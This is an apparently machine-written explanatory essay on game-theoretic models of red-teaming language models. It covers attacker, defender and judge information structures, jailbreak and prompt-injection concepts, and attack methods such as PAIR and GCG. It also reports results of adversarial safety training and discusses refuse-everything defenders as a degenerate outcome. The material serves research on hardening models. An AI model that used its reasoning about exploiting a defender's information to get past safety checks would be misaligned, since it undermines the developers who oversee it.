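# What each side observes in red-team games: attackers, defenders and judges

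## The red-team game and what its players can see

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before a hostile outsider does. For a large language model, an AI system that reads and writes text, this means writing inputs that make the model do something its developer trained it not to. A jailbreak gets the model to answer a request it should refuse. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in a web page, file or message that the model reads while it works for someone else. Red teams were originally groups of people, but developers now also use language models to write the attacks.

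Developers then use the red team's findings in adversarial training, where a model faces attacks and earns reward for resisting them. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, describe the automated attacker that OpenAI used to harden its GPT-5.6 model, and warn that models quickly overfit to the attack patterns in a fixed collection. Attackers can also overfit to a fixed target. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, found that an attacker trained against a frozen defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. When the defender kept learning too, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks.

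In red teaming, each side's best move depends on what the other side does, so the interaction can be modeled with game theory. *Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (2023) presented an early model of this kind, the Red Teaming Game, which treats a multi-round dialogue as a game tree with two strategic players. Earlier automated red teaming treated the defender as a static environment from which to extract toxic text.

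A red-team game has an attacker, a defender and a judge. The attacker writes inputs meant to make the model fail. The defender is the model, which has to resist those inputs and still help people with ordinary requests. The judge is the person, model or program that scores the exchange. The game's designer decides what each of the three can see. Changing what they see changes the game even if the rules and scoring stay the same, just as poker would be a different game if one player's cards were face up.

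### The order of play

In its simplest form a round has four steps, and the designer makes choices about information at every one of them.

1. **The seed or goal.** The attacker receives either a plain request to rewrite, harmful or benign, or an objective such as leaking a password. The designer decides whether the attacker also learns anything about the defender: its instructions, its past replies, perhaps its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network).
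2. **The attacker's prompt.** Many attackers reason in writing before they commit to a prompt, and the defender may or may not see that reasoning. Some designs also let the attacker try out drafts on the defender first.
3. **The defender's response.** The defender may have the whole conversation in view or only the latest prompt. If it reasons before it replies, the designer must settle whether the attacker gets to read the reasoning before the next turn.
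4. **The judge's score.** The judge may look at the reply alone, or at the reply together with the prompt, the seed and either side's reasoning. The players may know the criteria for the score, or know nothing about them.

In a longer conversation, steps 2 and 3 repeat before the judge gives its score. In training, that score determines the reward of both players. Liu and colleagues mix benign seeds with harmful ones because a defender trained only on harmful requests could win by refusing everything.

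### Histories, observation maps and information sets

Game theorists write such a game in extensive form, as a tree. Each node is a history, the full sequence of moves up to that point. The extensive form specifies who moves at each history, which moves that player can make, the probabilities of any chance moves, and the payoffs at each history where play ends. It also specifies which histories each player can tell apart.

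La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflections and Fragments*, set this out for a conversation of $N$ turns. At turn $t$ the attacker sends a prompt $x_t$ and the defender returns a response $y_t$. The history just before that response, written $h_t^-$, lists all the earlier prompts and responses in order and ends with the new prompt. At the third turn, for example, it is

$$h_3^- = (x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2, x_3).$$

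An observation map $O_t$ maps that history to what the defender observes. If the defender reads only the latest prompt, $O_t(h_t^-) = x_t$, and if it reads the whole history, $O_t(h_t^-) = h_t^-$. Histories with the same observation form an information set, and the defender must treat them all alike because it can't tell them apart.

Two people might use the same words to ask how to tell whether a phone is sharing its location. One may be afraid of being followed, while the other may have set up the tracking and want to keep the phone's owner from noticing.

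```
                      who is asking?
                     /              \
                benign              harmful
                   |                   |
              same prompt         same prompt
                   |                   |
              [defender - - - - - - defender]    one information set
               /      \            /      \
           answer   refuse     answer   refuse
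           useful   needless    harm     safe
                    refusal
```

The defender is at one of two nodes and cannot tell which, so it cannot plan to answer the frightened person and refuse the stalker. It can only choose a single probability of answering, which applies at both nodes. La Malfa and colleagues prove that, where such a prompt exists, a defender limited to the current prompt cannot both rule out harm and stay useful to the benign user. Earlier turns would help only if the two users had said different things in them.

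The classical version of this formalism records a player's information only when that player moves. Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) show in *Rethinking Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making* that this omits when a player learned something and whether the others know that the player learned it. They instead split each observation into a private part and a public part, which everyone receives and everyone knows that everyone received. Suppose a developer announces that its model rereads the whole conversation before each reply. An attacker who has read the announcement is in a different game from one who has to guess, although the defender's view is the same in both.

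### Strategy, equilibrium and value

A strategy gives a probability for each available move at every information set a player might reach. A best response is a strategy that does as well as possible against a given strategy of the other side. Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if each is a best response to the other, so neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

A game is zero-sum when one side's gain is always the other's loss. Write $u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D)$ for the attacker's expected payoff when the attacker plays $\sigma_A$ and the defender plays $\sigma_D$. If a successful attack pays 1 and a failed one pays 0, then $u$ is simply the probability that the attack succeeds. In a finite zero-sum game the minimax theorem guarantees a number $v$, the value, which the attacker can secure whatever the defender does and above which the defender can always hold the attacker:

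$$v = \min_{\sigma_D} \max_{\sigma_A} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D) = \max_{\sigma_A} \min_{\sigma_D} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D).$$

A player can randomise at every turn, or pick a complete plan at random at the start and follow it. The two methods are equivalent for a player that remembers everything, but may not be for a defender that sees only the current prompt. Suppose that answering either of two questions is harmless but answering both is not. A defender that tosses a coin once at the start can use it to choose which question to answer, but one that tosses a coin for each question will answer both a quarter of the time. La Malfa and colleagues therefore define the game's value over complete plans chosen at the start.

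Liu and colleagues use a short argument that makes equilibrium attractive to people who train models. If the judge's score is the defender's payoff and a plain refusal scores zero, the defender can secure at least zero by refusing everything. At an equilibrium the attacker has no better prompt, so no prompt can push the defender's expected score below zero. If negative scores mean unsafe replies, the defender is safe against every prompt.

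The argument is valid, but it guarantees less than it seems to. An expected score is an average, so a defender that randomises could still give an occasional unsafe reply. A reply also counts as safe here if the judge scores it as safe. La Malfa and colleagues show that if the game scores only malicious conversations, and refusing throughout never causes harm, a defender that refuses everything is already at equilibrium. To rule out such a useless model, the payoffs must penalise its uselessness.

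The argument also depends on the game being zero-sum. In *MAGIC* (2026), the attacker and defender have separate reward functions, so the attacker might have no reason to send a prompt that the defender handles badly. An ordinary Nash equilibrium would not rule out the bad reply, because the prompt is never sent. The paper instead uses a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to respond optimally to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends.

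### Exploitability, and why it depends on who sees what

No trained model sits exactly at equilibrium, so it helps to measure the distance. The exploitability of a defender is the payoff of the best-responding attacker minus the value of the game:

$$\text{exploitability}(\sigma_D) = \max_{\sigma_A} u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D) - v.$$

*Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) uses the same one-sided definition. Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) instead average both players' shortfalls in *Approximate Exploitability*, so figures from different papers are not always comparable. An attack success rate measured with one attacker is $u(\sigma_A, \sigma_D)$ for that attacker's strategy $\sigma_A$. The best response to $\sigma_D$ does at least as well, and possibly much better.

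The maximum in the formula is taken over the strategies that the attacker's observation map permits. A strategy may not prescribe different moves at histories that look the same to the player, so a coarser map permits fewer strategies. When Timbers and colleagues search for best responses in poker, they sample hidden cards consistent with what the player has seen, because searching from the true cards would produce a player that acts on information it does not have.

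The value also depends on the observation maps, which makes exploitability hard to interpret. Suppose a defender has time for only one check before it replies, so it can either decode scrambled text or look behind a fictional frame. The attacker picks one of these two disguises, and the attack succeeds, for a payoff of 1, whenever the check and the disguise do not match. If neither side sees the other's choice, both should choose by tossing a fair coin, and the value is 0.5. If the defender instead decodes 80% of the time, the attacker's best response is to use fiction every time, which succeeds in 80% of attempts. The defender's exploitability is therefore 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3.

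The defender behaves identically in each row below; only the information changes.

| What the players see | Best-responding attacker's payoff | Value | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither sees the other's choice | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| The attacker sees the check before choosing a disguise | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The defender sees the disguise before choosing a check, and ignores it | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |

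In the middle row, the attacker always wins, and exploitability is zero only because no other defender would do better. An exploitability figure therefore means little without the information structure, which is the full statement of what each player and the judge observe and when, and the game's value under that structure. The word "safe" can also mislead. In *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025), as elsewhere in game theory, a "safe" strategy is one with low exploitability, so a defender could be safe in that sense and still produce harmful text in every round.

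### Unseen moves, unknown aims and unknown scoring

People use "the defender doesn't know" for several different situations. *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (Harsanyi, 1967) distinguishes imperfect from incomplete information, as economists still do. A player has imperfect information when they have not seen some earlier move, and incomplete information when they lack full information about the rules, which for Harsanyi include everyone's payoffs.

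A defender that cannot see the first turn of a conversation has missed a move, and showing it the transcript fixes this. Even a defender that reads every word may not know whether the user means harm. In game theory terms, it doesn't know its opponent's type, meaning the opponent's private characteristics, such as its aim. A longer transcript may offer clues to the type but need not reveal it.

Harsanyi showed how to turn unknown types into unseen moves. Chance draws the type at the start from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only its own part of the draw. The phone example above has this form, with "who is asking?" as the opening move. Someone has to supply the distribution, though, and nobody has a reliable figure for the share of users who mean harm. La Malfa and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the adversary pick the worst malicious aim. A defender that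 never fails under that assumption also never fails under any distribution of malicious aims. This is the right standard for catastrophic requests. For everyday requests it seems too strict to me, because it ignores how rare the worst case is.

Attacker and defender may both see every move, and even know each other's aims, without knowing what the judge counts as harmful. This is incomplete information under Harsanyi's definition, which includes cases where a player is unsure of its own payoffs. *General Bayesian Games and Equilibrium* (Battigalli, 2023) sets a stricter standard, under which information is incomplete whenever the rules or preferences are not common knowledge. Two players who had each read the judge's rubric, its written list of criteria, would still have incomplete information by this standard if neither could count on the other having read it.

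The main practical difference between an unknown aim and an unknown rubric is that the aim changes from one conversation to the next, while the rubric usually stays the same for a whole training run. The players therefore have time to work out the rubric from their scores.

### What play reveals and what training teaches

An observation map describes what a player sees during a round. Players can also get information through training, so a designer who closes a channel during a round may leave it open in training.

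A best-responding attacker cannot see the defender's hidden moves, but it takes the probabilities of those moves as given when choosing a strategy, so it needs some way to learn them. Osborne (2005), in *Strategic and extensive games*, explains Nash equilibrium as a steady state in which people have played the same game many times against changing opponents and know from experience what the other side tends to do. Reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned reward, supplies that kind of experience. Timbers and colleagues note that freezing one player turns the game into a single-player problem, so standard reinforcement learning can search for the best response.

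An attacker that sees only the defender's replies during play can therefore still learn the defender's weak points in detail through training. Similarly, the defender never sees the seed, but if the judge does, the reward carries some information about it back to the defender. Liu and colleagues train on equal numbers of harmful and benign seeds, which pushes the defender towards a refusal rate that suits that mix, though the mix in real traffic may be very different.

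Rewards may also stop when training ends. Kovařík and colleagues point out that a player knows what reward it received only if its observations include that reward. A deployed model typically gets no score after each reply, so it has to rely on what it learned earlier.

Agents can also build up experience outside their weights. In *RvB*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) set a red team against a blue team without training either, and both agents start each round afresh. The blue team patches the target system, and the red team then attacks the patched version without seeing the logic behind the patch. On a pharmacy management program with ten selected vulnerabilities, the blue team's success rate reached 90% by the fifth round, while the red team's count of successful exploits rose from five to seven. Huang and colleagues say the red team's uncertainty about the defence falls or stays the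 same in every round. This is slightly too strong, because Bayes' rule, the formula for updating beliefs on evidence, guarantees it only on average. A surprising patch can leave an attacker less sure than before.

### The channels a designer can open or close

Five channels carry most of the information in a red-team game. The last column lists what a player may learn from reward even when the channel is closed during play.

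| Channel | Who would see it | Closed | Open | What reward may teach anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The defender's internals | Attacker | Replies only (black-box access) | Instructions, token probabilities, activations and weights (white-box access) | Which kinds of attack tend to work |
| The attacker's aim and past moves | Defender | The current prompt only | The whole conversation, and even the seed | How often prompts of a given kind turn out to be harmful |
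| Each side's private reasoning | The other player | Final prompts and replies only | The full chain of thought, before the next move | Habits of reasoning that show in the other side's moves |
| The judge's evidence | Judge | The reply alone | The conversation, the seed, both sides' reasoning and any actions taken | Which parts of an exchange the judge never checks |
| The judge's criteria | Attacker, defender or both | No rubric | The full rubric | Which replies score well |

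## How the outcome changes when a player sees more

Opening or closing one of these channels changes the value of the game, and in a small game the change is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, both disguises offered the attacker the same prize, but in most systems some weaknesses matter more than others. Suppose an attacker has two routes into a model. Route A yields something worth 2 to the attacker, such as working malware, and route B yields something worth 1, such as a page of abuse. The defender can cover only one route, and an attack on a covered route gets nothing. The defender loses whatever the attacker gains.

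| | Defender covers A | Defender covers B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes A | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker takes B | 1 | 0 |

Suppose neither player sees the other's choice, and the defender covers A with probability $q$. Route A then pays the attacker $2(1-q)$ on average and route B pays $q$. The attacker will take whichever pays more, so the defender does best by making them equal:

$$2(1-q) = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

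The attacker then averages 2/3 on either route. If the defender covered A less often, the attacker would average more than that by taking A, and if the defender covered A more often, the attacker would do so by taking B. The attacker can guarantee the same average of 2/3 by taking A with probability 1/3, whichever route the defender covers, so the value of the game is 2/3. The attacker takes A, the more valuable route, only a third of the time because the defender usually covers it.

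If the attacker sees which route the defender has covered before choosing a route, it always takes the open one. The defender then loses 1 by covering A and 2 by covering B, so it always covers A, and the value rises to 1. If the defender sees the attacker's choice first, it covers that route, and the value falls to 0.

### A signal that is sometimes wrong

Real leaks rarely reveal the defender's choice with certainty. An attacker might guess which check is running from the wording or timing of a refusal, and sometimes guess wrongly. Suppose the attacker gets a signal that indicates which route is covered and is correct with probability $r$, whichever route that is. The signal gives no information at $r = 1/2$ and fully reveals the defender's choice at $r = 1$.

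An attacker that trusts the signal gets through with probability $r$. It earns 1 each time it does so when A is covered and 2 when B is covered, so on average it earns

$$rq + 2r(1-q) = r(2-q).$$

It could also ignore the signal, and earn $q$ by always taking B or $2(1-q)$ by always taking A. Doing the opposite of what the signal suggests is never better than trusting it. As the defender covers A more often, trusting the signal pays less and always taking B pays more. The defender's best choice is where the two are equal:

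$$r(2-q) = q \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = \frac{2r}{1+r}, \qquad v(r) = \frac{2r}{1+r}.$$

The formula gives 2/3 at $r = 1/2$ and 1 at $r = 1$, as it should. Always taking A would earn $2(1-r)/(1+r)$, which is no better when $r$ is at least 1/2. A defender that still covered A two thirds of the time would concede $4r/3$, which is more than necessary whenever $r$ is above 1/2.

At equilibrium, the attacker doesn't fully trust the signal. If the signal indicates that A is covered, the attacker takes B. If it indicates that B is covered, the attacker takes A with probability $1/(1+r)$ and otherwise takes B anyway. Even when the signal is 90% accurate, most reports that B is covered are wrong, because in that case the defender covers A about 95% of the time. Such a report is right only one time in three, for any $r$ below 1.

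The same method works when the defender instead gets a signal about the attacker's route. An attacker that takes A with probability $p$ earns $(1-r)(1+p)$ against a defender that trusts the signal and $1-p$ against one that always covers A. These are equal at $p = r/(2-r)$, so the value of the game is $2(1-r)/(2-r)$.

| Accuracy of the signal | Value if the attacker has it | Value if the defender has it |
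|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 0.6 | 0.750 | 0.571 |
| 0.75 | 0.857 | 0.400 |
| 0.9 | 0.947 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

The attacker gains most from the first improvements in signal accuracy, while the defender gains most from the last. When accuracy rises from 0.9 to perfect, the attacker gains 0.053 and the defender gains 0.182. This pattern is specific to this game, but the direction of change in each column holds generally.

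### Garbling, and why the direction is general

In 1953 the statistician David Blackwell worked out when one source of information is better than another for a single person making a decision. *Comparison of information structures in zero-sum games* (Peski, 2008) extended the comparison to two-player zero-sum games. In these games, a player is never worse off when its own information improves or its opponent's gets worse.

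"Worse" here has an exact meaning, which Blackwell called garbling. To garble a signal is to replace it with another, drawn at random in a way that depends only on the original signal. Gensbittel, Pęski and Renault (2021), in *Value-Based Distance Between Information Structures*, write $u(k,c',d)$ for the probability that the state of the world is $k$ while player 1 receives the signal $c'$ and player 2 receives $d$. If a garbling $g$ turns $c'$ into $c$ with probability $g(c \mid c')$, the new information structure is

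$$(g.u)(k,c,d) = \sum_{c'} u(k,c',d)\, g(c \mid c').$$

In the covering game, randomly flipping a 90% accurate signal a quarter of the time makes it 70% accurate (0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7). The 70% signal is therefore a garbling of the 90% signal, but no garbling of the 70% signal can produce the 90% one.

Better information can't hurt a player, because the player can garble its own signal. An attacker with the 90% signal can privately flip it a quarter of the time and then play whatever it would have played with the 70% signal. The defender sees what it saw before, so every defence does exactly as well as before. The better-informed attacker therefore has all the old strategies and some new ones. Its guarantee is the most it can secure against the worst possible reply, and a maximum over a larger set can't be smaller. Conversely, a noisier signal shrinks the opponent's options, so it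 can't raise the opponent's guarantee.

This is close to saying that a player can always ignore what it doesn't need. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel (2022), in *Zero-Sum Games Involving Teams Against Teams*, warn that this reasoning is invalid in games, even zero-sum ones. An opponent who knows that a player has learned something may change its own play in response. The warning applies to the loose version of the argument but not to the argument from guarantees, because a guarantee already allows for any response the opponent could make. In a zero-sum game, each player's equilibrium payoff equals its guarantee, so the player has no payoff above the guarantee to lose.

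Peski's theorem also says exactly when one information structure is better than another for player 1 in every zero-sum game. Structure $u$ is at least as good as $v$ if and only if some garbling of player 1's signal in $u$ gives the same result as some garbling of player 2's signal in $v$. One direction takes a single line, in which $g_1$ garbles player 1's signal and $g_2$ garbles player 2's:

$$\text{val}(u) \ge \text{val}(g_1.u) = \text{val}(v.g_2) \ge \text{val}(v).$$

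The converse is harder to prove: if no such pair of garblings exists, player 1 does worse under $u$ in at least one zero-sum game. Many structures are not comparable, so the theorem gives no general answer when a designer swaps one channel for another, for instance by replacing an attacker's access to the conversation history with access to token probabilities. The theorem also concerns signals about a state drawn by chance, whereas the signal in the covering game is about the opponent's move. The argument about private garbling applies to both kinds of signal.

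Showing both players the same information can also shift the outcome in either player's favor. *State Information in Bayesian Games* (Cuff, 2009) gives an example with two equally likely states. Player A may name the state or pass, and naming the wrong one is ruinous. Player B names a state at the same time. If A names the state correctly, A wins 3 when B also names it and nothing otherwise. If A passes, A wins 1 when B is wrong and nothing when B is right.

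| Who knows the state | Value to player A |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 |
| Only A | 3/2 |
| Only B | 0 |
| Both | 3/4 |

Each player gains by learning the state, whatever the other knows. Revealing the state to both players favours A here only because of the particular payoffs. Similarly, a designer who shows a conversation history to both attacker and defender cannot assume which side it will favour.

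Gensbittel and colleagues measure a signal by the largest change in value it could cause in any zero-sum game with payoffs between −1 and 1. By that measure, a second signal is worth no more to a player who already has a first than to one who doesn't, provided that, once the state is fixed, the first is independent of everything else the players observe. Under a similar condition, a signal can be worth more when the opponent has also learned something new. They also find that if both players are almost always almost certain of the state, with an error of at most $\varepsilon$, the value is within $20\varepsilon$ of what it would be if the state were common knowledge. The bound is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is well under 0.1, but it means that small doubts about who knows what don't change the value much.

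Beyond this, theory places few limits on how a game's value can vary with the players' information. *Evaluating Information in Zero-Sum Games with Incomplete Information on Both Sides* finds two general properties, that each player gains from knowing more and that the value function satisfies a form of concavity. It also proves that any function with both properties is the value function of some zero-sum game. How much a channel matters therefore has to be worked out from the details of the game.

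### Public strategies and secret draws

An attacker may know how a defender behaves in general without knowing what it will do this time. In the covering game, suppose the attacker learns that the defender covers A two thirds of the time, but doesn't see which route it has covered today. Route A gives the attacker an average of 2 × 1/3 = 2/3, and route B gives 1 × 2/3 = 2/3. The attacker still gets 2/3, as it did before it knew the probabilities, and gets more only if it learns which route the defender has covered today.

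The defender should therefore keep the draw secret, but gains nothing by keeping an optimal strategy secret. Cryptographers have a similar rule, Kerckhoffs's principle, that a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

In game theory, a Stackelberg leader is a player who announces a strategy and can't go back on it. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from randomly choosing a pure strategy to commit to, because the random choice is revealed before the other player moves. If a defender covers A with probability two-thirds and B otherwise, and the attacker sees which it chose, the defender concedes 1 when it covers A and 2 when it covers B. That averages 4/3, so the defender would do better to cover A every time. Conitzer also points out that in zero-sum games, the best mixed strategy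 to announce is the same as the best one to play in secret.

Work on red-team training sometimes blurs this distinction between a strategy and a move. *MAGIC* contrasts its own sequential game with one by Liu and colleagues, in which it says the two players move simultaneously. But in the formula *MAGIC* gives for Liu and colleagues' game, the defender draws its reply after receiving the prompt, so the players choose only their strategies simultaneously.

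A draw has to be unpredictable as well as have the right frequencies. Cuff considers a repeated version of the game above in which player B sees the states and player A learns about them only through a compressed message from a helper. A's best strategy is to name the state a quarter of the time and pass otherwise. A standard compression code can reproduce those frequencies, but it makes A's moves a fixed function of the states. B knows the code and can work out every move in advance, so A's average payoff drops from 3/4 to 0.

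The covering game also allows only one attempt. If the defender redraws before each attempt and failures carry no penalty, an attacker that keeps trying route A gets through at least once in five attempts with probability $1-(2/3)^5$, about 87%. If the defender keeps the same draw, the attacker learns which route is covered after one failure. Randomising therefore helps a deployed model only to the extent that something limits retries.

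### When a player gains by being watched

When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, a player can do better by letting the other see its strategy. Conitzer uses this game, where each cell gives player 1's payoff and then player 2's.

| | Player 2 plays L | Player 2 plays R |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays U | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| Player 1 plays D | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

If both choose in secret, player 1 plays U, which is better whatever player 2 does. Player 2 expects this and plays L, so each gets 1. If player 1 can commit to D and player 2 can see the commitment, player 2 prefers R and player 1 gets 2. Player 1 can do even better by committing to play D with probability 0.51 and U otherwise. Player 2 still prefers R, and player 1 averages 2.49. As the probability of D falls towards one half, player 1's average payoff approaches 2.5.

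von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove that the advantage is general. A leader's equilibrium payoffs are, as a set, at least as high as that player's payoffs in any Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game. The same holds for correlated equilibria, where a mediator may privately recommend moves to each player.

The advantage of committing first depends on the other side seeing the commitment. *Commitment and observability in games* (Bagwell, 1995) found that even slight noise in the observation could eliminate it. *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game* (Turocy, 2016) gives payoffs for Bagwell's example. The leader gets 5 by visibly committing to action S and 4 when both players move simultaneously. With a signal of the leader's action that is right 99% of the time, a follower who was certain that the leader had played S would dismiss any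 contrary signal as an error. The leader could then switch to the other action, C, and get 6, so committing to S with certainty can't be an equilibrium.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, show that this conclusion depends on ruling out mixed strategies. With Turocy's payoffs, there is also an equilibrium in which the leader plays S with probability 0.99, matching the accuracy of the signal, and gets about 4.99. As the signal gets worse, the leader's payoff in this equilibrium falls slowly, to 4.5 at 75% accuracy. Below that, Turocy finds, the equilibrium no longer exists until the signal is so bad that it is reliably wrong. An experiment reported in *Perfect versus imperfect observability* varied the quality of the signal across four versions of a similar game, and experienced players did not behave as Bagwell predicted. A little noise seems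 to cost a leader little in practice.

In *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*, Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) describe two programs used in physical security. ARMOR randomised checkpoints and dog patrols at Los Angeles International Airport, and IRIS scheduled US air marshals. Both were designed for attackers who would watch the pattern before acting. The researchers proved that, in a large class of these games, any strategy that is optimal against an attacker who watches first is also an equilibrium strategy against one who doesn't, so the defender can use it without knowing whether anyone is watching.

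The result requires that any guard who can cover a set of targets can also choose to cover only some of them, and that the attacker strikes only one target. The covering game meets both conditions. In a counterexample from Korzhyk and colleagues, the first condition fails because the defender must cover two targets, one harmless to lose and one costly, either together or not at all. Its only alternative is to guard two others that nobody wants to attack. The attacker prefers the harmless target as long as the defender covers the pair no more than half the time. If the attacker can see the defender's strategy, the defender can cover the pair exactly half the time, which leads the attacker to the harmless target and gives the defender a payoff of 9.5. If the attacker can't see the strategy, the defender will be tempted to cover the pair all the time. The attacker anticipates this and attacks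 the costly target, and the defender's payoff is −2.

Observation can also be partial. *Computing Equilibria with Partial Commitment* (Conitzer, 2016) treats a player's power to commit as a matter of degree, measured by how much of its strategy the other side can observe. This is closer to an AI developer's position, since a developer may publish a model's rules and refusal rates but not its weights.

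### When information hurts the player who gets it

More information can hurt a player when the players share some interests, as in the following game. Player 1 either stays out, which gives each player 1 point, or trusts player 2. If trusted, player 2 can choose a compromise that gives each player 2 points, or guess which of two equally likely states is true. If player 2 guesses, player 1 gets nothing, and player 2 gains 3 points for a right guess and loses 3 for a wrong one.

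If player 2 doesn't know the state, guessing is worth 0 on average, so player 2 would choose the compromise. Player 1 can therefore trust player 2, and both get 2. If player 2 knows the state, guessing is worth 3 and beats the compromise. Player 1 expects this and stays out, so both get 1 instead of 2.

Player 2 would like to promise not to use the information, but once player 1 has trusted it, player 2 has no reason to keep the promise. The harm also depends on player 1 knowing that player 2 is informed. If player 2 learned the state in secret, player 1 would still trust it and player 2 would get 3. Some information is also too unreliable to do harm. If a signal is right with probability $r$, guessing from it gives player 2 an expected payoff of $6r - 3$, which is more than the compromise gives only when $r$ is above 5/6.

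Bassan, Gossner and Zamir (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, show that information can help or hurt players in nearly every combination. It can help both players, only the one who receives it, or only the one who doesn't, and it can also hurt both. Hogeboom-Burr and Yüksel construct a game in which two teams try to match a hidden number, and each team's expected cost rises from 1/6 to 2 when everyone learns the number.

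Extra information never lowers the payoff a player can guarantee itself, but it can remove what the player gets above that guarantee. In the game of trust, player 2 can guarantee itself 1 whether or not it knows the state. Without the information it gets 2, because the players share an interest in the compromise. The possible loss is small in a nearly zero-sum game. If the two players' payoffs always add up to within $\varepsilon$ of some constant, neither can get more than $2\varepsilon$ above its guarantee at a Nash equilibrium, since the other would then be getting less than its own guarantee. Extra information can therefore lower its recipient's equilibrium payoff by at most $2\varepsilon$.

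### Is safety training zero-sum?

Whether this matters for red teaming depends on how opposed the attacker and defender are. In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) argue that safety training is inherently not zero-sum. Their main example is gibberish. A defender should answer benign requests and deflect harmful ones by offering safe information on a related subject. Gibberish does neither, so it earns the defender a low score. If the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, an attacker can win by making the defender produce gibberish, even though a real attacker would not want it. Paulus and colleagues say that this makes the attacker's task too easy and that training will not come close to the equilibrium.

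Their method, AdvGame, swaps the rewards instead of negating them. The attacker gets a reward when the defender complies with a harmful request or deflects a benign one. It therefore has to disguise one kind of request as the other, and it gets no reward for gibberish. A separate check stops it from changing the meaning of the original request.

The attacker and judge see the original request and whether it is harmful, but the defender sees only the rewritten prompt. The attacker and defender are separate models because Paulus and colleagues think a network able to write harmful attacks can't be a safe defender. The judge picks the better of two replies, which language models do more reliably than giving numerical scores. Training then makes the preferred text more likely. During training, the attacker and defender generate text from a moving average of their recent weights, which smooths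 out sudden changes.

Paulus and colleagues trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B, and compared them with the original models and with Self-RedTeam, the zero-sum method of Liu and colleagues. HarmBench and WildJailbreak are collections of test prompts. PAIR uses a language model to refine its attacks on the target, and GCG uses the target's weights to search for strings of characters that bypass its safeguards. These are the results for Qwen, in percent.

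| Test | Original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks, HarmBench | 31.6 | 16.8 | 4.7 |
| Successful attacks, WildJailbreak | 69.6 | 41.1 | 8.5 |
| Successful attacks, PAIR | 45.0 | 37.2 | 7.2 |
| Successful attacks, GCG | 61.6 | 23.4 | 25.3 |
| Benign WildJailbreak prompts answered | 100.0 | 98.4 | 94.4 |

These are large improvements, except against GCG, which uses unreadable strings that AdvGame doesn't train against. Llama lost more helpfulness as it became safer. The success rate of WildJailbreak attacks fell from 58.6% to 6.4%, but the share of benign prompts Llama answered also fell, from 98.8% to 69.9%.

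The results are weaker evidence on whether the game should be zero-sum, because AdvGame differs from Self-RedTeam in its rewards, its separate models, its judge and its use of averaged weights, and no experiment changes the rewards alone. The closest comparison is a version of AdvGame trained on numerical scores, which keeps the swapped rewards and separate models. HarmBench attacks succeeded against it 14.9% of the time, compared with 16.8% for Self-RedTeam. The gap was wider on WildJailbreak, at 22.3% against 41.1%. Removing the averaged weights from the full method raised the HarmBench figure from 4.7% to 19.9%, and replacing the paired comparisons with separate scores raised it to 14.1%. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the judge and the training method. Numerical scores may also work better with a different training setup. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) trains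 both sides on them with extra measures to keep the defender useful, and trains the attacker in advance so that the defender doesn't dominate.

Other researchers defend zero-sum rewards. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026) argues that they stabilise training and prevent degenerate solutions in which both sides' scores improve together. Its judge rates each reply from 1 (a refusal or safe redirection) to 5 (full compliance with a prohibited request), and the two players receive complementary rewards. Because this score measures harm, gibberish would presumably count as fairly safe, and the attacker would have no reason to seek it. The gibberish problem thus comes from combining zero-sum rewards with a score that also measures usefulness. Dropping usefulness from the score would avoid the problem but bring back the defender that refuses everything.

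The gibberish argument matters less at equilibrium than in training. Suppose a player scores 1 when the reply is what that player wanted and 0 otherwise. The defender always scores 0 for gibberish, but it scores 1/2 on average if it tosses a coin to decide between answering and deflecting, even if it has no idea which is right. A competent defender therefore never produces gibberish. Without gibberish, one player's gain is again the other's loss, and the monotone result holds. Paulus and colleagues are best read as making a point about training, where the defender is still far from competent and an attacker can exploit its mistakes. An attacker with zero-sum rewards might use a better view of the defender to find gibberish faster, which would make the extra information useless for safety.

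Their proof that the game has a unique equilibrium also depends on what the defender sees. They find the best reply for each combination of prompt, original request and type of request, as if the defender could see all three. The proof doesn't cover the trained defender, which sees only the prompt and, as Paulus and colleagues note, has to infer the rest. If a harmful and a benign request can lead to the same prompt, as in the phone example, this defender's best reply depends on how often the attacker sends each.

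Real attackers share some interests with defenders that have nothing to do with gibberish. Korzhyk and colleagues note that an attacker's payoff may include the cost of mounting an attack or its propaganda value, which the defender may care little about. In their model, an attacker may also move from a heavily guarded, sensitive target to an unguarded one of little value, which leaves both sides better off. A developer might achieve something similar by showing people how heavily it guards against help with weapons, if some of them would then settle for something less harmful. Hiding the level of protection would give up this deterrent, but the developer would still need to hide the result of any random draw, such as which conversations it will inspect closely.

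## What the attacker learns about the defender

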